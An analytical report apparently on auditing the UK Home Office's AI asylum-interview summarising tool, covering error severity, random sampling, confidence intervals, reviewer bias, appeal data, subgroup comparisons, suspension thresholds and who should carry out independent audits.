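| Severity | Wrong statement | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Misspells a street name | Leaves out the claimant's primary school |
| Significant | Gives the wrong month for an arrest | Leaves out that police also arrested her cousin |
| Critical | Says she never joined the party she belonged to | Leaves out her release between two arrests, so her account looks contradictory |

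An audit could count significant and critical errors as material and record minor ones separately.

The Home Office uses a different test for live summaries. Its marking form has five criteria, but only two can make a summary fail. In a September 2026 reply that Illingworth quotes, the department said a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score its consistency, meaning factual agreement with the transcript, at 2 or below. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot make it fail.

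A specialist could fail an accurate summary as not useful if it leaves out that police tortured the claimant, but the rule does not require the specialist to do so.

The standard for an orientation aid, which can leave things out, is a poor one for safety when some officers may rely on the summary. The specialists have already scored the 203 summaries for relevance, so the department could publish those scores without checking anything again.

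### Drawing the sample

Software should pick summaries at random from a complete list, so that every summary has a known chance of selection. The list should include grants, refusals and withdrawn claims from every office. Open Rights Group calls the Home Office's method "dip sampling", a term that can mean either a random sample or whatever files are convenient. If the specialists chose mostly long, difficult interviews, the results would make the tool look worse than it is.

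If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 17% to 28% in the first review and about 11% to 20% in the second. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples.

Open Rights Group objects that the Home Office checked just 0.3% of the summaries. This percentage relies on an estimate of the total, because nobody outside the department knows how many summaries the tool produced. The estimate is based on the department's average of 17,515 asylum cases a month, which gives about 70,000 over four months.

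The estimate is probably too high. According to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament, the tool became operational on 27 April, so it had run for only about three months by the end of July, which would give about 55,000 cases and a share of 0.4%. The monthly figure is also for cases rather than summaries, and some of those cases may not have reached an interview. If the tool produced only 20,000 summaries, the specialists checked 1% of them.

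The share makes almost no difference to the accuracy of the result, which depends mainly on how many summaries the specialists checked. The margins below assume a true failure rate of 15%:

| Summaries checked | Summaries produced | Share checked | Margin of error, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203 | 70,000 | 0.3% | 4.9 points |
| 203 | 20,000 | 1% | 4.9 points |
| 50 | 500 | 10% | 9.4 points |
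| 1,000 | 70,000 | 1.4% | 2.2 points |

An office that checks 50 of its 500 summaries can estimate its failure rate much less precisely than the Home Office could by checking 203 out of 70,000, because precision depends mainly on the number checked. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many checks.

The share of summaries checked does matter for protecting individual claimants. If 15% of 20,000 summaries were defective, officers would receive 3,000 defective ones, and the specialists would have found 30 of them. The authority can use a sample to estimate how often the tool fails, but a sample cannot replace checks on each case.

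### Checking against the source record

The reviewer should read the transcript and list the material facts before opening the summary, then mark which facts are missing from the summary or wrong in it. A reviewer who starts with the summary will find it as hard as an officer does to notice missing facts, because nothing in the summary points to them.

Software should hide the officer's decision until the reviewer has finished. A reviewer who knows that the claim failed may treat an omitted fact as unimportant because the officer evidently did not need it, while one who knows that the claimant later won an appeal may judge the same omission too harshly.

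A second person should independently mark some of the same summaries. The Home Office's second reviews suggest that its specialists often disagree. Of the 56 summaries that had a second review, 26 did not fail it. If those 56 included all 45 summaries that had failed the first review, plus 11 that reviewers had flagged, the second reviewers overturned at least 15 of the 45 failures.

The 139 summaries that passed did not get a second review, so the department's procedure can correct a wrong failure but not a wrong pass. The second-stage figure of 15% may therefore be too low. If a second reviewer had failed 5% of those 139, the seven extra failures would have raised the rate to 18%. An authority can avoid this bias by also sending a random share of the passes to second review.

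### Why the new figures are not comparable with the pilot's 9%

According to the Electronic Immigration Network, Open Rights Group describes the 22% and 15% rates as significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. Chance alone probably does not explain the gap between 9% and 22%. If the 334 logged cases are those left after the pilot's specialists removed 9% of the summaries, the specialists reviewed about 367 summaries, and the 95% interval for the pilot's rate would be about 6% to 12%.

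But the specialists applied different standards. In the pilot, they removed summaries that were inaccurate or "had missing information", according to the evaluation quoted in Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025). Under the later rule, missing information alone does not make a summary fail, so the pilot's standard might have failed more than 22% of the live summaries. However, accurate summaries fail under the later rule if specialists do not find them useful, and the pilot may have kept those.

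The cases also differed, since the pilot covered two offices in 2024 and the live tool serves every asylum office. The live tool may also use a different prompt or model. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the figures whether the tool has become worse.

The Home Office could compare pilot and live summaries by mixing 200 from the pilot, including those it removed, with 200 live ones and having the same specialists mark them all under one rule. This would take about 327 hours at 49 minutes per summary, roughly the time a pilot officer took to review a transcript with a summary. A failure rate of 15% or 22% is worrying even without this comparison.

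### Measuring the effect on decisions

After marking the summaries, the auditor should read the decisions to see whether officers corrected the errors. Suppose 30 of 203 sampled summaries are defective, and six of the resulting decisions repeat a false statement or overlook a fact the summary left out. Errors would then have reached the decision in 20% of the cases with defective summaries (95% interval about 10% to 37%) and in roughly 3% of the whole sample. The auditor would still have to judge whether each error changed the outcome.

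A randomised comparison would give stronger evidence, because it would also detect effects that are not visible in the letter. The authority would withhold the summary in a random half of cases and have reviewers score the decisions without knowing which half they came from. Detecting a fall in satisfactory decisions from 51% to 45% would require about 1,100 decisions in each half.

Tuckett reports that the Home Office scored 3,040 routinely sampled decisions in the year to October 2025, so a comparison of this size could take about nine months and need no extra scoring. Unreliable scores are a bigger obstacle, since senior caseworkers found only 38% of the specialists' checks on decisions satisfactory in that year. Random disagreement between scorers would make a real effect harder to detect, so the department should improve the scoring first.

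The existing quality checks do not measure the tool's effect. When asked how the department would keep inaccurate summaries from officers, the minister said in a reply published on Parallel Parliament that quality assurance checks whether the officer considered all the documents submitted. Illingworth points out that this does not check the summary itself.

### Appeals and grants

Appeal results give a biased measure of wrong decisions. Only refused applicants can appeal, and those with lawyers are better placed to do so. A tribunal may also hear new evidence, so a claimant can win even though the officer decided correctly on the original file. Another claimant may lose because the tribunal never learns of a fact left out of the tool's summary.

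The authority can also lower the success rate of appeals without improving any initial decisions. Suppose 100 refused claimants appeal and 50 of them would win. If the authority withdraws 30 of those 50 refusals before the hearings, claimants win 20 of the remaining 70 appeals, and the success rate falls from 50% to 29%.

A Home Office unit reviews some refusals before appeal. Tuckett found that 74% of the refusals the unit withdrew in 2024 were wrong or partly flawed. This figure covers only refusals that the unit had decided not to defend, so it is not an error rate for all refusals. Tuckett also found that a change of computer system had left the department unable to send appeal outcomes back to the offices that made the decisions.

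Appeals are also too slow to give early warning, since asylum appeals take more than a year on average. The authority should still read successful appeals, because they can reveal kinds of error the auditor did not think to look for.

The sample must include grants as well as refusals. A summary can omit a fact that counts against a claimant, such as a different account she gave in an earlier claim, and nobody will appeal if the officer then grants protection. In August and September 2025, a Home Office team examined 47 grants from a set of 348 and found that 37 lacked enough evidence for a decision, according to Tuckett. This shows how many problems an authority can miss if it examines only refusals. However, Tuckett calls it one limited exercise, and it isn't evidence against the summarising tool because it took place before the tool's rollout.

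### Comparing groups

A tool can work well for some claimants and badly for others without this showing in its average failure rate. Open Rights Group asked how the errors behind the pilot's 9% were distributed by nationality and language. A sample of 203 summaries is too small to answer that. A nationality that makes up a tenth of it would have only about 20 summaries, of which about three would fail at a 15% failure rate.

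The number needed in each group depends on the two error rates, *p₁* and *p₂*:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The constant 7.84 corresponds to the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power. The test therefore has a 5% chance of finding a difference when the groups do not differ, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size.

| Error rates to tell apart | Summaries needed in each group |
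|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 10% and 15% | About 680 |
| 10% and 12% | About 3,800 |

Checking 200 summaries for each of ten nationalities, at 49 minutes per summary, would take about 1,630 hours and cost about £65,000 at £40 an hour. Testing the ten groups separately would give about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the tool treated them all equally. An authority should therefore choose a few comparisons in advance, such as interviews with and without an interpreter, and combine results over several months as long as the model and prompt stay the same.

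Auditors can deliberately sample more summaries from a small group than its share of claimants, but they must then correct the overall error rate. Suppose speakers of one language make up 5% of claimants but 200 of the 800 summaries in a sample. If 20% of their summaries and 10% of the others contain a material error, the raw rate is 12.5%. Weighting each group by its real share of claimants gives 10.5%.

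The counterfactual test compares each file with a copy in which one detail has been changed, so it needs fewer files. But it measures only the effect of that detail. It would miss, for example, any harm caused by less complete transcripts of interviews held through interpreters.

All of these comparisons require data on who the claimants are. In 2023 inspectors recommended that the Home Office routinely collect data on vulnerability and protected characteristics. Tuckett found that the recommendation was still open and that its deadline had been extended to the end of March 2026. According to Parallel Parliament, the department intends to publish updated equality assessments. Error rates by group would be the most useful addition to them.

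### What to publish

The authority should publish the number of summaries produced, the sampling method, the marking form and the counts at each severity, with uncertainty intervals. It should also state which versions of the model and prompt each set of results covers. Transcripts must stay private, and the authority may need to merge small groups so that nobody can identify a claimant, but totals like these reveal nothing about a person or about how to deceive an officer.

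The labels given to decisions also affect an audit's results. Home Office officials have proposed using "correct decisions with errors" for decisions with significant errors, and for those with a critical error if the outcome was probably right. Tuckett warns that this could increase the proportion of poor decisions counted as correct. Publishing the number of decisions in each existing category would avoid the problem.

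Reports from officers cannot replace checking a sample of the tool's output. According to Illingworth, the feedback inbox for the summarising tool received seven reports in four months, while the specialists found 45 failures in 203 summaries. He rightly treats the seven reports as evidence of how officers use the inbox rather than how often the tool fails, because busy officers rarely use a voluntary channel.

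### Setting the level at which to suspend the tool

An authority should decide what failure rate it will tolerate before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to justify any result. The Home Office's marking rule sets a pass mark for a single summary but not for the tool as a whole.

The limit should depend on how often defective summaries affect decisions. In the earlier cost estimate, about four extra appeals per 1,000 claims would cost as much as the officers' time that the summaries save. If one defective summary in five led to an extra appeal, a material error rate of only about 2% would cancel the saving. If one in 50 did, the break-even rate would be about 19%. These figures leave out the harm to claimants, so a humane limit would be lower.

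Suppose an authority chooses 5% and checks 203 random summaries. It could apply this rule:

| Summaries with a material error | 95% interval | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | Entirely below 5% | Keep using the tool |
| 5 to 16 | Includes 5% | Check more summaries at once |
| 17 or more | Entirely above 5% | Suspend the tool |

If the sample was random, the Home Office would have suspended its tool under this rule, whether it counted the 45 failures or the 30. Some of those failures may have been summaries that specialists found unhelpful rather than wrong, but material omissions that were not counted as failures could offset them.

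The best argument against suspending the tool is that officers without a summary write their own notes, which may also leave out facts. An auditor can test this by marking officers' notes on some of the same interviews under the same rule. If the notes omit just as much, suspending the tool would lose the time it saves and gain little accuracy.

Suspending the tool would be easy, because officers can work from the transcript alone, as they did in the pilot when specialists removed a summary. Decisions they have already made are harder to deal with. The authority should review refusals from the period when the tool was failing, starting with those where, according to the log, the officer never opened the transcript.

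A change of model should trigger a new audit. Bot Mutiny, reporting on a WIRED article, writes that OpenAI will retire GPT-4 in January. The Home Office's asylum tools reportedly use GPT-4o, so the retirement may not affect them directly. If the Home Office has to change models, it could first check a random sample of 150 summaries that the new model writes for closed cases. If none contained a critical error, the Home Office could be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the model's summaries of such cases would contain one.

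### Using one model to check another

Software could make audits much cheaper by reading every output. The US State Department may already be testing something similar on visa decisions. Ahluwalia Law's *How AI Is Changing U.S. Visa Adjudication in 2026*, a law firm's marketing page, lists "an experimental post-adjudication quality review system called ARRE". The page does not explain what ARRE checks or whether it uses a language model.

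This is weak evidence. The department's December 2024 inventory lists no visa tools, although the department may have added one since. The law firm also overstates American policy. It writes that the budget office's memorandum classifies AI used in immigration contexts as high-impact, but the classification depends on how the tool's output is used. ARRE is therefore best treated as unconfirmed. If it works as its name suggests, it reviews officers' finished decisions, so it would itself need an audit.

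A second language model can compare a summary with its transcript in seconds, but it may miss the same things as the one that wrote the summary. If both give too little weight to the middle of a long interview, for example, agreement between them is poor evidence that the summary is complete. Choosing a model from another company may reduce this risk, but models from different companies can learn from much of the same text.

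People can estimate how many defective summaries the second model misses by checking a random sample of those it didn't flag. Suppose the model reads 1,000 summaries and flags 200, and people confirm that 100 of those are defective. An authority that stopped there would report a 10% error rate. If people also check 200 of the 800 unflagged summaries, chosen at random, and find 10 defective ones, they can estimate that about 40 of the 800 are defective. The overall error rate is then about 14%, and the model has caught 100 of about 140 defective summaries.

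### Who should carry out the audit

The Home Office does not plan an independent audit. Illingworth quotes its reason, that the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". But officers are already using the tools on real claims, and a new tool is likely to have faults that nobody has found. A large audit could go out of date if the department changes the tool every few weeks, which is a good reason to run small, repeated independent audits instead of having none.

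The department has also been slow to follow the government's own guidance. In a June 2026 briefing with SOAS University of London, Open Rights Group reported that the Home Office had confirmed it did not follow the principles of the AI Playbook, citing the pilots in its explanation. This explains only the pilots, which ended before the Playbook was published in February 2025, because the full rollouts came five and fourteen months after publication.

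Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), written by barristers, concludes that the department has not adequately assessed, by the Playbook's standards, how the tools affect the quality of decisions or how far they discriminate. An audit that measured the quality of decisions and compared results across groups would fill both gaps.

In spring 2026 a minister said on Parallel Parliament that the department's analysts planned follow-up evaluations "in due course". In October, according to Bot Mutiny, a spokesperson told WIRED that the department had committed to publishing updated evaluations of the rollout. Neither statement gave a date.

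The search tool warrants less confidence. In April the minister said specialists were still testing it, but by August his successor had confirmed that the testing had ended, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. An auditor could draw a random sample of officers' questions from the log and compare the tool's answers with the full country notes.

The specialists' 203 checks are a form of quality assurance, so Open Rights Group overstated the problem when it said in its October findings that the summaries have none. The more accurate criticism is that the department wrote the marking rule, chose the sample and marked it itself, and released the results only in response to outside requests.

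Auditors from the department's own staff understand asylum law, can read the transcripts without new privacy arrangements, and can fix a fault quickly. But they answer to managers who want the tool to succeed.

The borders inspectorate is the most obvious outside auditor. Under the UK Borders Act 2007, the chief inspector can examine how officials make decisions, how they treat claimants, whether they comply with discrimination law, and the country information the Home Office compiles. That remit covers both asylum tools. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, writes that the inspectorate was considering an investigation and had asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing its topics for 2027. The inspectorate would not confirm which topics it was considering.

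The inspector can recommend that the department suspend a tool but cannot order it to do so. The Home Secretary receives each report before publication and may remove passages that could harm national security or endanger someone. Tuckett sent his asylum report to her on 5 March 2026, and it appeared in June, which would be a long wait for a warning about a faulty tool. His inspectors read 102 case files, enough to roughly estimate the overall failure rate but far too few to compare nationalities.

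Inspectors can find uses of AI that an audit of approved tools would miss. Tuckett found evidence that officers had used Copilot and ChatGPT in asylum interviews and decision letters without permission. Managers told him they had dealt with these cases. A list of official summaries would not include text written with these tools, so an auditor should also read a random sample of decision letters, regardless of which tools officers say they used.

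The data regulator, the Information Commission, has a narrower role. According to Bot Mutiny, it is investigating the Home Office's refusal to tell Open Rights Group how staff use the tools and what training they received. The investigation could lead to the release of useful documents, but it does not test whether the tools are accurate. The regulator can also enforce the rule that personal data must be accurate, although its staff are not specialists in which facts matter to an asylum claim.

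Outside researchers can bring statistical skill and have no stake in the result, but leaked asylum transcripts could endanger claimants or their relatives, so the researchers would have to work inside a secure system. They would also need specialists in asylum law to judge which omissions matter.

In the safest arrangement, an outside statistician would draw the sample and set in advance the rule for suspending the tool. Home Office specialists and independent asylum lawyers would mark the summaries separately, without seeing the decisions, and the inspectorate would publish the results. For the search tool, Open Rights Group suggests involving the Independent Advisory Group on Country Information, whose members already know the subject. The Home Office would still pay for the audit and decide whether to act on it, but would no longer control the marking or the timing of publication.
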